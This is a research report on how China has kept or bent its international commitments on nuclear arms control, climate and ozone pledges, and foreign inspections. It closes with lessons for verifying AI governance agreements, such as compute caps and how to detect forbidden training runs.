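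China's conditions for joining arms talks have also shifted. In 1982 it said it would join negotiations on reductions if the two superpowers halved their arsenals and stopped testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons. By 1988 it was asking for "drastic" or "substantial" cuts instead, as Gill and Medeiros note. Washington and Moscow have since cut their combined stockpiles by more than four-fifths from the 1980s peak. Gallagher thinks they had essentially met the original conditions by 1996, and that China signed the test ban partly in response. But China didn't join talks on reductions, and because its later condition doesn't specify a number, it can keep saying the cuts aren't deep enough.

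Beijing now argues that three-way talks would be unfair while the arsenals are so unequal. *How China uses the Non-Aligned Movement to avoid nuclear accountability* (Ashtakala, 2026) counters that this argument weakens as China's arsenal grows, and that Beijing borrows the language of developing countries to avoid scrutiny. Beijing's refusal to join the talks fits both the status and the power views.

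China and the United States have rarely held talks on nuclear arms control. Their officials met in November 2023, and China then declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan.

### The accusation of a secret test

In February 2026 the United States accused China of breaking the test ban. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, said China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden them by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless and said Washington wanted a pretext to resume its own nuclear tests. Donald Trump had announced the previous October that the United States would resume testing.

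Independent evidence doesn't settle whether the American claim is true. The treaty's monitoring network recorded two very small seismic events that day, twelve seconds apart. The network can detect explosions equal to about 500 tons of TNT or more, and the head of the treaty organization said both events were far below that. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal from the Lop Nur region that would fit an explosion but might also fit an earthquake. It could neither confirm nor refute the claim.

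Decoupling, which means setting off an explosion in a cavity to muffle it, adds to the uncertainty. According to a 2012 study by the US National Academies of Sciences that Liang cites, a cavity in rock could make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller. A 400-ton test might look like one of 10 to 20 tons. American officials have since described the alleged explosion as a 10-ton one, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

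Ashtakala writes that China has restricted the flow of data from monitoring stations on its own territory and refuses transparency at the test site. That makes an innocent explanation harder to confirm, but it isn't evidence that a test took place. If Washington is right, the state itself committed the breach, since no company could have done it alone, and it tested at a level where it could expect to avoid detection. Sceptics of the status view would expect that kind of cheating. For now, the accusation is too uncertain to count for or against any view.

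The United States and China have at least privately discussed visits to each other's nuclear sites. According to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), CNN reported in October that China had first suggested the visits, which would include national laboratories. Senior Chinese officials denied to the Arms Control Association that they had proposed them.

### General words at Shenzhen

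Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces had expired in February, and Trump wanted a new one that included China. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) deals with nuclear weapons in the last of its four points, after UN reform, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court. The three leaders repeated the 1985 sentence about nuclear war and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but they set no limits or dates.

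Xi's statement before the meeting didn't repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China joins arms control, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). He may have dropped the condition, or merely avoided an argument with his guests. Trump's account suggests that China still makes the demand in private, since he told Fox News that China asks whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons.

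American negotiators tend to dismiss statements like this one because they set no numerical limits. Gallagher argues that Chinese officials take them more seriously, because China has long valued declared intentions more than numerical limits with detailed checks. If so, Beijing may have been sincere. But it gave up nothing by signing, because it had already endorsed the same words with the other four recognized nuclear powers in January 2022. Xi also gained some standing by hosting the other two and calling all three countries the main victors of the Second World War.

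### Which view each episode favours

The United States pressed China on its nuclear and missile exports in the same years, with similar threats and rewards, but Medeiros found that American policy changed the nuclear exports much more. Pressure alone can't explain that difference. By the mid-1990s most developing countries had accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so breaking it would have embarrassed China before governments whose approval it wanted. The missile rules came from a small Western group, and few of those governments cared whether China followed them. A supporter of the power view could reply that Pakistan already had the means to make a bomb by then, so China gave up less by ending unsafeguarded nuclear help than by ending missile sales. China's reputation and Pakistan's existing capability probably both mattered.

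| Episode | View it favours | What that view explains poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1992 | Status | The sale of ring magnets to Pakistan a few years later |
| Signing the test ban and keeping the moratorium | Status | China's leaders had decided that their deterrent needed no more tests |
| Ending nuclear sales to Iran, 1997 | Power, with some support for status | The pledge went beyond what the treaty required, for technology that Chinese industry could get elsewhere |
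| Missile promises, 1988–2002 | Power | China published detailed rules that others could hold it to |
| Reactors at Chashma | Power | China could point to India's exemption as unequal treatment |
| Larger arsenal and refusal of limits | Power | China kept its force small for years when it could afford more |
| Shenzhen declaration | None clearly | Signing cost nothing, so every view can account for it |

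The table has no row for the performance view, although that view helps explain why American threats worked. Sanctions mattered to Chinese leaders in the 1990s because growth depended on foreign trade and technology, so a government that needed growth had reason to give up arms sales to protect a much larger market. But these agreements are a poor test of the performance view, because missile parts and warhead designs hardly affected the daily lives of Chinese citizens, who could neither reward the Party for restraint nor blame it for cheating.

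## Climate and ozone pledges: what China promised and delivered

Climate and pollution pledges test the performance view better than arms control does, because they affect electricity supplies, factory jobs and the air people breathe. China emits nearly a third of the world's carbon dioxide, so whether it keeps these pledges also matters a great deal to other countries.

### From refusing limits to setting its own

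The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding emission limits for rich countries only. China defended that division for years, arguing that countries that had grown rich on coal and oil should cut first. Shortly before the 2009 climate conference in Copenhagen, China announced its first numerical target, a 40 to 45 percent cut in carbon intensity from its 2005 level by 2020. At the conference it still refused a binding limit and resisted international checking of its emissions data.

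Carbon Brief's *Five key climate questions for China’s next ‘five-year plan’* calls carbon intensity, or emissions per unit of GDP, the cornerstone of China's climate commitments since Copenhagen. An intensity target suits a government that needs growth because it allows emissions to rise as GDP grows. China's current target is a 17 percent cut over five years. If GDP grows 5 percent a year over that period, it ends up about 28 percent larger, and emissions rise by about 6 percent even if China meets the target. With a 17 percent cut, emissions fall only if growth averages less than about 3.8 percent a year.

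In a joint announcement with Barack Obama in Beijing in November 2014, Xi Jinping said China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. This was the first time China had set a date for its total emissions to stop rising. Obama promised that American emissions would be 26 to 28 percent below their 2005 level by 2025. The Paris Agreement, adopted a year later, requires every government to submit a climate target and report on progress, but each government chooses its own target and has no legal duty to reach it. China promised to cut its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP by 60 to 65 percent from 2005 to 2030.

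Xi went further in September 2020, telling the UN General Assembly that China's emissions would peak before 2030 and that it would be carbon neutral before 2060, removing as much carbon dioxide as it emits. That December he raised the 2030 intensity target to "over 65 percent" and promised at least 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar power. In September 2025 he announced China's first target for an absolute cut in greenhouse gas emissions, to 7 to 10 percent below their peak by 2035.

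### The targets beside the results

| Announced | Target | Result so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Carbon intensity 40–45% below 2005 by 2020 | About 48% below by 2020 | Met early |
| 2014 | Emissions peak around 2030 | Flat or falling since March 2024 | Probably met early |
| 2015 | Carbon intensity 60–65% below 2005 by 2030 | About 55% below by 2025 | Lower end within reach |
| 2020 | Carbon intensity more than 65% below 2005 by 2030 | About 55% below by 2025 | Likely to be missed, unless the new official method counts |
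| 2020 | At least 1,200 GW of wind and solar by 2030 | Passed in 2024; more than 2,000 GW by October 2026 | Met six years early |
| 2020 | Carbon neutrality before 2060 | – | Too early to judge |
| 2021 | Carbon intensity 18% lower in 2025 than in 2020 | 12–13% lower by the older method | Missed |
| 2021 | Coal use to fall gradually in 2026–30 | Official aim is now a plateau | Weakened |
| 2025 | Emissions 7–10% below their peak by 2035 | Slightly below the peak | Modest |
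| 2025 | 3,600 GW of wind and solar by 2035 | More than 2,000 GW | Set below the recent pace |

The emissions figures come mostly from Lauri Myllyvirta of the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), an independent research group. China's CO2 emissions rose 0.8 percent in 2024, according to HuffPost's *China's CO2 Emissions Haven't Risen For 18 Months, Analysis Finds*, and probably fell 0.3 percent in 2025 (Myllyvirta 2026, *China’s CO2 emissions have now been ‘flat or falling’ for 21 months*). *China’s quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid* (Myllyvirta 2026) reports that they fell 3.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the largest quarterly drop since the COVID-19 lockdowns of 2022, and were down about 0.5 percent for the year to date. These annual changes are small enough that emissions could still rise again, so it is too soon to be sure that they have peaked.

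China can reach its 2035 target for wind and solar without building faster. It needs about 1,600 more gigawatts in a little over nine years, or roughly 175 a year, and it added more than 400 in 2025. It could meet the target comfortably even after this year's slowdown in solar. Beijing seems to prefer targets it expects to beat, so meeting one is weak evidence that the pledge changed anything.

### How a missed target nearly disappeared

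China's clearest failure was missing its 18 percent target for 2021–25. The London School of Economics (LSE) puts the actual cut at 12.4 percent. IDDRI, a French policy institute, blames slow growth in the COVID years and continued reliance on heavy industry. LSE says China would have needed a 23 percent target for 2026–30 to make up the lost ground, but Beijing set a target of 17 percent.

By the government's account, though, China barely missed its target. Dialogue Earth's *China’s new carbon target tests balance between GDP growth and climate action* calculated a 13 percent cut from the annual statistics, while the new five-year plan gives 17.7 percent. The figures differ because the government quietly changed its method. The older figures counted only emissions from burning fuel, and the new ones add emissions from industrial processes, such as the carbon dioxide limestone releases when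 it is made into cement.

There are good scientific reasons to count those emissions. But a collapse in property investment had cut demand for cement, so the change added a source that was already shrinking. The change also affects the 2030 pledge. If carbon intensity was 48.4 percent below its 2005 level in 2020, then successive cuts of 12.4 percent and 17 percent would leave it about 62 percent below in 2030, clearly short of the promised 65 percent. With a first cut of 17.7 percent instead, the result is almost exactly 65 percent. (This is only approximate, because the new method would change the earlier figures too.) China could therefore declare that it had met a major international pledge when it had missed it under the method in use when the pledge was made.

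Beijing has not capped total emissions for 2026–30. Teng Fei, an energy economist at Tsinghua University, told Dialogue Earth that the economy is too uncertain for a cap. A difference of one percentage point in annual growth changes output by about 5 percent over five years, which corresponds to 600 to 700 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The University of Maryland's Center for Global Sustainability (2026) expects control of total emissions to take priority once they have peaked. A cap would constrain the economy less by then.

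### Smog, oil and solar panels

The performance view has a simple explanation for the pledges, which is that cutting coal and oil also helped the Party at home.

Smog made this urgent. In January 2013 the US embassy's air monitor in Beijing recorded fine-particle pollution about 35 times the World Health Organization's daily guideline at the time. The embassy had published its readings since 2008, and in 2012 a Chinese vice-minister had asked foreign missions to stop publishing such data. By then many residents checked the readings daily, and the city had begun publishing its own. Premier Li Keqiang declared a "war on pollution" in March 2014, eight months before the announcement with Obama. Beijing's average level of fine particles fell from about 90 micrograms per cubic metre in 2013 to 58 in 2017 and about 30 in 2024.

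But smog can't explain all of the climate policy. Filters on power station chimneys catch particles but not carbon dioxide, so a government that wanted only to reduce smog could have fitted filters and kept burning coal.

Energy security gave China another reason to change fuels. China imports most of its oil, and in 2026 the war on Iran disrupted shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. *China's CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use* (Myllyvirta, 2026) reports that China cut its oil imports by 32 percent in the second quarter while passenger and freight traffic held steady or grew. Much of the cut came from drawing down stockpiles, but electric vehicles replaced 36 million tonnes of oil in the first half of the year, more than Britain used in the same period. Electric cars and plug-in hybrids made up 67 percent of passenger car sales in September.

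China also leads the world in making those vehicles, solar panels and batteries. It stayed in the Paris Agreement when the United States announced its withdrawal in 2017 and again in 2025. Status helps explain this, since staying made China look responsible next to the United States. A simpler reason is that China had little to gain by leaving, because its factories profit when other countries switch to clean energy.

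### Why coal plants kept coming

At a summit hosted by Joe Biden in April 2021, Xi promised that China would gradually reduce its coal use in 2026–30. Severe power shortages began that autumn. Approvals of coal-fired power stations then rose to a ten-year high of 112.8 gigawatts in 2023, according to MERICS, a German research institute on China. The sectoral plans published in 2026 say only that coal use should "enter a plateau". CREA's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* finds no binding cap on power stations' coal use.

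Beijing weakened its promise after blackouts had made it harder to keep, and that timing supports the performance view. Coal is China's most secure fuel because most of it comes from Chinese mines, so concern about energy security favoured both coal plants and solar panels. Energy security can therefore explain either choice in hindsight, but it is a poor predictor unless an analyst can say which fuel leaders will turn to in a crisis.

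Local interests also favored coal. A power station brings a province construction work, tax revenue and electricity that the province controls. When Beijing gave provinces the power to approve coal plants in late 2014, approvals surged, and the central government spent the next few years suspending or cancelling projects. In the first half of 2026, power companies opened 30 gigawatts of coal capacity, the most in any first half since 2016, and retired less than 3. Another 204 gigawatts are under construction.

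These plants will not necessarily raise emissions. Coal-fired generation fell 3.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026 even as new plants opened, so the average plant ran for fewer hours and earned less. But their owners want to recover their investment, and the electricity market favours them. Myllyvirta explains that the grid fixes coal generators' prices and the volumes sent over long-distance lines months in advance. Plants then have little reason to reduce output when the wind picks up. In the first half of the year, the grid wasted so much wind and solar power that emissions from power stations rose 3 percent, even though China was building clean capacity quickly. Official figures have greatly understated the waste, and the government has recently stopped publishing the monthly data.

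### Central orders and local enforcement

Beijing sets pollution targets, but local governments have to enforce them, often against factories that provide their tax revenue. When the central government made air quality one of the targets that affect officials' promotion, some officials manipulated the readings instead of reducing pollution.

Local governments in Hebei and Shandong, two heavily industrial provinces near Beijing, under-reported emissions, disabled monitors and delayed enforcement. Environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton yarn into the intakes of air monitors in 2016 so that the monitors would sample cleaner air. The head of the environmental bureau in Linfen, a coal city in Shanxi province, had people block six monitoring stations or spray them with water about a hundred times in 2017 and 2018. Courts convicted officials in both cities.

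Less obvious manipulation of pollution data may have been more common. The economist Michael Greenstone and colleagues found that reported levels of coarse particles rose by about 35 percent as soon as China replaced manual reporting with automatic monitors in the early 2010s. The air had not suddenly become dirtier, so the earlier reports had probably been too low.

Beijing responded in 2016 by taking over operation of more than 1,400 air monitoring stations from the local governments it was judging. It also began sending central inspection teams to every province. Officials of ministerial rank led the teams, which spent about a month in each province, took complaints from the public and could refer local leaders for punishment. By the end of the first round in 2017, more than 18,000 people had faced disciplinary action.

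The campaign helped clean the air, but it encouraged officials to overreact. Some closed all the small factories in whole districts, including factories that met the rules. In the winter of 2017, officials in parts of Hebei removed coal stoves before gas heating was ready, leaving homes and schools cold. The central government then told local governments to stop blanket closures.

The inspectors also had less success when national priorities changed. In January 2021 a central team publicly criticized the National Energy Administration, itself a central agency, for allowing too many coal plants in regions with polluted air. Approvals resumed after the power shortages months later. The inspection teams can make local officials follow central policy, but they can't stop national leaders from abandoning a promise.

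### A banned gas in the wind

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. It warms the climate and depletes the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Countries agreed to stop making it under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, and reported production had ended worldwide by 2010. After that, emissions should have come only from leaks from a shrinking stock of old foam and equipment, which scientists call the bank.

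Two networks of remote stations measure CFC-11 in the air. Sunlight in the upper atmosphere destroys about 2 percent of it each year, but old foam and equipment were still leaking the gas, so its concentration fell by only 0.8 percent a year between 2002 and 2012. After that, the decline slowed to about 0.5 percent a year. Destruction had not slowed enough to account for this, so emissions must have risen. The gap in concentration between the two hemispheres had also grown, which suggested a source in the north. Scientists announced the discovery in May 2018 and estimated that emissions averaged about 67,000 tonnes a year in 2014–16, 13,000 more than in 2002–12.

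Global measurements couldn't show which country the emissions came from, so researchers turned to Gosan, a station on the South Korean island of Jeju, and Hateruma, on a small Japanese island near Taiwan. Both are downwind of eastern China for part of the year. When polluted air arrives, the concentration of CFC-11 jumps above its background level. The scientists explain in Dialogue Earth that they used weather data to simulate the paths of these plumes, then looked for the pattern of emissions on the ground that best matched the jumps.

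Findings published in May 2019 traced much of the rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–17 than in 2008–12. Inside Climate News' *Scientists Track a Banned Climate Pollutant’s Mysterious Rise to East China* reported that this was at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. The *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), from the treaty's scientific panel, later gave a central estimate of 60 percent, plus or minus 40 percentage points. Few other regions have stations close enough to measure such emissions, so the rest could have come from elsewhere in China or from other countries.

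Air measurements can't show which factory is responsible for emissions. In 2018, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, sent investigators to Chinese foam makers and found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 (*New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*). The gas was cheap and made good foam, and many of its users were small firms that could easily escape notice.

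Chinese officials at first said the illegal amounts they had found were too small to explain the rise. But the environment ministry inspected more than a thousand foam companies, closed illegal production sites and posted supervisors at plants that make carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province fined a company that had bought about 850 tonnes of CFC-11 and sentenced its legal representative to ten months in prison.

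By 2019 eastern China's emissions had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year, some 10,000 less than in 2014–17 and probably below their level before the rise. Global emissions dropped by 18,000 tonnes, or about 26 percent, between 2018 and 2019. Chipperfield and colleagues attribute roughly 60 percent of the global decline since 2014–17 to eastern China. They expect the episode to delay the ozone layer's recovery by only 0.4 to 1.3 years globally and by up to about three years over Antarctica.

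### Did exposure cause the fall?

Qing Liang, a NASA scientist who worked on the research, told Meteorological Technology International that actions in China, and perhaps elsewhere, seemed to have caused the drop. A domestic campaign against smog probably started the decline, and foreign exposure then completed it. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride and of CFC-12, a related gas that factories often make alongside CFC-11, fell one to two years earlier than emissions of CFC-11 itself. Production in eastern China may therefore have begun to decline in 2017, before the world knew about it. Central inspection teams were visiting the same provinces at the time to deal with smog, and may have shut some of the producers by accident.

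Some researchers doubt that new production explains the whole rise. *Banked CFC-11 contributes to an unforeseen emission rise and sets back progress* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) argues that leaks from the old bank, which includes foam in walls and refrigerators, contributed. Leaks may explain part of the rise, but they don't explain well why emissions fell when inspectors started visiting factories. Inspections give illegal producers a reason to stop, but they don't stop old foam from leaking.

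Later evidence on compliance is mixed. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) concludes from new air measurements that China has phased out CFC-12. But NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) warned that gaps in monitoring made it impossible to tell whether all the unexpected CFC-11 emissions had stopped.

China's record on HFC-23 looks worse. This powerful greenhouse gas is a by-product of making a common refrigerant, and global emissions have been as much as eight times what countries' reports implied. Atmospheric studies have traced a large part of these emissions to eastern China. In September 2026 China's environment ministry said that the country was well ahead of its targets for hydrofluorocarbons, the family that includes HFC-23, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency. Those targets cover how much companies make and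 use, so progress on them does not show how much HFC-23 escapes as a by-product.

Other governments have applied little pressure over HFC-23. At a meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the treaty's members encouraged countries to share HFC-23 measurements voluntarily but failed to agree on new monitoring stations, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Detecting emissions may not be enough if no government follows up with the kind of publicity and pressure that CFC-11 received.

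### What carries over to AI

China far exceeded its pledges to build things, such as wind farms, but fell short of its pledges to burn less coal. Most proposed limits on AI resemble the coal pledges. WAICO's plans to spread AI skills and technology should therefore be easy for Beijing to carry out, while a compute threshold would require it to hold back an industry it wants to expand.

Beijing accepted carbon-intensity targets long before it would discuss an absolute cut in emissions, because intensity targets leave room for growth. A rule that developers must test every new model would also leave that room, since the number of tests grows with the industry. If governments agree to cap the calculations used to train a model, they should also agree on exactly how to count them. Otherwise a change of method could bring a model under the cap, as one nearly brought China's carbon intensity within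 its target.

AI limits also lack most of the domestic benefits that helped the climate pledges. Beijing residents can see cleaner air and solar companies profit from the energy transition, but nobody sees a prevented AI accident and few firms profit from restraint. Under the ozone treaty, foam makers could switch to other gases, and an international fund paid developing countries, including China, to do so. AI developers have no such fund and no comparable substitute for computing power.

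AI safety commitments might be easier to enforce than the CFC-11 ban in one respect. Small, scattered workshops made CFC-11, whereas the largest training runs need big data centres that only a few companies can afford. Beijing could supervise those data centres directly if it wanted to, without relying on city governments that hope to keep them busy. Smaller training runs would be harder to monitor.

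Violations of an AI agreement would be harder to detect than CFC-11 emissions. CFC-11 drifted to Korea, where anyone with the right instruments could measure it without Beijing's cooperation. Even so, five years passed between the start of the extra emissions and their public discovery. A forbidden training run can look like ordinary computing from outside. The delay did little harm to the ozone layer, but an agreement meant to prevent a dangerous AI system might have failed long before anyone noticed.

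## Foreign inspection: when China has allowed it and when it has refused

The stations in South Korea and Japan traced CFC-11 to eastern China without needing Beijing's permission. Most other checks require it, because inspectors have to enter China or see records held only there. China has agreed to some of these requests and refused others. It has let international inspectors into chemical plants hundreds of times, but it would not give the World Health Organization (WHO) the full records of its first COVID-19 patients.

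Four questions help in comparing cases like these: what the inspectors could see, who they were, whether other countries faced the same rules, and what China would have lost by refusing. If equal treatment matters most to Beijing, China is likely to have let inspectors in wherever the rules were the same for everyone, and if the consequences of refusing matter most, wherever it had a lot to lose.

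### Hundreds of visits to chemical plants

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check compliance with the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. They had carried out more than 726 inspections in China by July 2025, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) reports 701 by the end of 2024, including 508 at civilian industrial sites. It adds that no other member has received more inspections, which partly reflects the size of China's chemical industry.

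Most of these visits are routine. Each government declares the plants that make or use certain chemicals above set quantities. The OPCW picks some of them, gives a few days' notice and sends a team to check the equipment and records against the declaration. Plant operators can withhold trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

The remaining inspections include visits to former chemical weapons factories, which China declared when it joined, and to places where the Japanese army abandoned chemical weapons in the Second World War. By May 2023 workers had recovered 98,293 of perhaps 700,000 abandoned weapons, according to *China*, a profile by the American nonprofit NTI. Beijing wants inspections of these weapons. In the white paper, China says Japan has missed four deadlines for destroying them and asks the OPCW for stronger supervision and verification.

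The convention also has a much tougher procedure, the challenge inspection, which lets one member demand a short-notice visit to any site on another's territory, including military sites. No member has ever demanded one, so nobody knows how China would respond.

Other governments besides China also worried about this procedure. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009) describes how the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections in 1984 but retreated after the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev indicated in 1988 that he could accept them. In 1991 the United States proposed a much slower procedure, which China, India, Iran and Pakistan cautiously supported. Negotiators settled on short-notice inspections with "managed access", which lets the host shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

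Staying out of the Chemical Weapons Convention would have hurt Chinese companies, because members may not trade some chemicals with non-members. The rules are formally the same for every member, but a 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. China passed no such exemption. Medeiros noted in 2001 that China had put a vice-premier in charge of carrying out the convention.

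The chemical inspections are good evidence that Beijing doesn't object to foreign inspectors as such, but weaker evidence of how it would treat requests to inspect places it wants to hide. NTI cites an April 2024 report in which the US State Department questioned China's compliance with the biological weapons ban because of military research on marine toxins. An OPCW team inspecting a declared fertilizer plant would have no reason to visit a laboratory doing such research.

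### Civilian nuclear sites on China's own list

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must put all their nuclear material under safeguards, the accounting and inspection system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The five recognized nuclear powers don't have to, but all five have volunteered some sites. China's voluntary agreement took effect in 1989. China gives the agency a list of civilian facilities, and can later take facilities off it. The agency decides which of them to inspect. It has chosen only a few, including a Russian-supplied uranium enrichment plant in Shaanxi province, because it prefers to spend its limited budget on countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons.

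China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs presents this as voluntary openness. It points out that in 2002 China became the first of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to complete the domestic procedures for an Additional Protocol, which gives the International Atomic Energy Agency more information. In most countries such a protocol helps inspectors look for undeclared nuclear work, but China's mainly covers its dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons.

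Inspectors learn almost nothing from these arrangements about the weapons programmes of China or the other four countries. Refusing them would have done China little harm beyond some awkwardness with foreign suppliers of nuclear technology. China has become less open about its civilian plutonium. China and eight other countries agreed in the 1990s to publish their stocks every year, but China stopped after its report for 2016 and faced no penalty. Around that time it was starting work on fast reactors, which can produce plutonium well suited to weapons.

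The white paper explains this by saying that each country should decide on nuclear transparency voluntarily and in light of its own security. According to Gallagher, Chinese experts regard verification as an integral part of a binding treaty, but Beijing may reject measures it would accept in a treaty if they are proposed as a stand-alone gesture of openness.

### Monitoring stations run by Chinese staff

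The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations around the world. The CTBTO (2023), the organization building the network, plans twelve facilities in China: six seismic stations, three stations that sample the air for radioactive particles, two that detect low-frequency sound, and one laboratory.

Under the treaty text in the Acronym Institute's *The Treaty Provisions*, each host country owns and operates its stations and sends the data to an international centre, which shares them with every member. China therefore doesn't have to admit resident foreign staff, and the stations reveal nothing about its weapons unless it tests one.

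Even so, China was slow to get its stations certified. The CTBTO reported that formal testing of them began in 2013, and the first certificates came in December 2016, twenty years after China signed the treaty. The sixth came in August 2025, for a station in Kunming, and work on certifying two more began that October. China seems to have treated certification as a low priority rather than refused it, because it has hosted the organization's staff and workshops throughout. But it would probably have finished sooner if delay had carried real consequences.

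### Thirty votes out of fifty-one

Instruments can detect a tremor but may not identify its cause, so the test ban allows on-site inspections by an international team, which can search up to 1,000 square kilometres for radioactive gas, craters or signs of drilling. China objected to such inspections at first, then accepted them in principle. The hard bargaining was over who could send a team and on what evidence.

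The United States wanted what negotiators called a red-light rule, under which inspectors would go in unless the treaty's 51-member Executive Council voted to stop them. China wanted a green-light rule, under which inspectors could go in only if two-thirds of the council (34 members) voted in favour. India, Pakistan, Israel and Russia also wanted inspections to be hard to approve. Israel feared that hostile neighbours would use them to get into its nuclear site at Dimona.

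In May 1996 the Dutch chairman, Jaap Ramaker, proposed that inspections require approval by a simple majority, which meant 26 votes. China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, replied that sending inspectors was a matter of substance, for which the treaty required two-thirds. When Ramaker kept the simple majority in his next draft, at the end of June, Sha said China couldn't sign the treaty as it stood. In August, Chinese and American diplomats negotiated alone and settled on 30 votes. According to Johnson, this was the only substantive change to Ramaker's June text.

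Those four extra votes make an American request somewhat harder to approve. North America and Europe, including Russia, hold 17 seats on the council. Even if all 17 backed the request, the United States would need 13 votes from Asia, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America instead of nine.

China said it feared espionage and interference in its affairs. It also objected to inspections triggered by national intelligence, arguing that only a few countries had spy satellites and that they could choose what to reveal. Sha complained of "a self-assumed mandate as a 'world police'". He had handled China's side of a 1993 dispute in which the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China eventually agreed to a search in a Saudi port with American experts present. The inspectors found no such chemicals, and the United States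 declined to apologize.

China proposed an international satellite network so that all members would see the same pictures, but most governments thought it too expensive. China also failed to keep intelligence out of the treaty, because American officials said the Senate would never approve a treaty that excluded it. The final text lets governments use their own intelligence if they obtained it in line with international law. In return, host countries may shield sensitive sites unrelated to nuclear testing, and a government that makes a frivolous request may have to pay for it.

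Every member had the same duty to accept inspectors, so unequal obligations can't explain China's resistance. But a country with better satellites can gain more from the same rule. Gallagher describes a similar problem in the military exchanges of the 1990s. American officers showed Chinese visitors sensitive sites and expected the same in return, but Chinese officials thought it too dangerous and embarrassing for a much weaker country to reveal as much. Weakness may therefore lead a government both to want secrecy and to see equal access as unfair.

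*China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a summary of a Stanford University report, says that until late in the talks China held firm on its concern that inspections could be abused, then accepted a treaty it wasn't entirely satisfied with. Rejecting the treaty would have isolated China alongside India. Bargaining hard carried less risk, because Washington badly wanted China to sign. Because the treaty isn't in force, its inspection rules have never had a real test, and no member can demand an inspection to settle the American accusation that China tested a nuclear device in 2020.

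### How American inspectors got to see Chinese audits

The clearest example of China changing its mind about foreign inspection concerns auditing. After the fraud at the energy company Enron, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit companies listed in the United States, wherever those firms are based. Its inspectors read audit working papers, which record how an auditor checked a company's claims, for example by asking a bank to confirm how much cash the company held. The board came to inspect firms in more than fifty foreign jurisdictions, but China refused to allow inspections.

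In 2009 Chinese regulators ruled that audit working papers must stay in China and that foreign inspections there should rely mainly on Chinese regulators. They cited sovereignty and the state secrets law. The concern about secrets had some basis, because the companies listed in New York included state-owned oil producers and telephone operators, whose audit papers might describe pipelines or government contracts.

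A series of frauds at Chinese companies then cost American investors a lot of money. In 2012 the US Securities and Exchange Commission took action against the Chinese affiliates of the largest accounting firms for withholding papers, and the firms said that handing them over would break Chinese law. An agreement in 2013 let the American board ask for papers in specific investigations but gave it no right to inspect the firms. A trial inspection a few years later didn't lead to regular access either.

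Meanwhile, refusing cost China very little. Alibaba raised $25 billion in New York in 2014 even though American inspectors couldn't examine its auditor's work.

That changed after April 2020, when Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that it had invented roughly $300 million of sales. In December Donald Trump signed a law that would bar a company's shares from American exchanges if inspectors had no access to its auditor for three years in a row. China had tightened its own rules in March 2020, when a revised securities law took effect that forbade anyone to send such documents abroad without official approval.

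In December 2021 the board formally found that it couldn't inspect audit firms in mainland China or Hong Kong. By the following spring about 260 Chinese companies, together worth around $1.3 trillion, faced possible expulsion from American exchanges. In April Chinese regulators proposed dropping the requirement that foreign inspections rely mainly on them. On 12 August five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Two weeks later Chinese and American regulators signed an agreement.

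The 2022 agreement between Chinese regulators and the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, let the board choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting Beijing, see complete working papers and interview the auditors' staff. Chinese regulators instead stressed that the obligations were equal, that the Americans would receive papers through the Chinese side and that Chinese officials would take part in the interviews. The inspections took place in Hong Kong, not on the mainland. More than thirty American staff spent nine weeks there, examined eight audits by two firms and found serious deficiencies in seven. In December 2022 the board announced that it had full access for the first time.

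This case is especially useful because the inspectors, the papers and the secrecy law were much the same in 2022 as in 2014, but refusing had become far more expensive. China's economy was also weak in 2022, so its private companies needed foreign money more.

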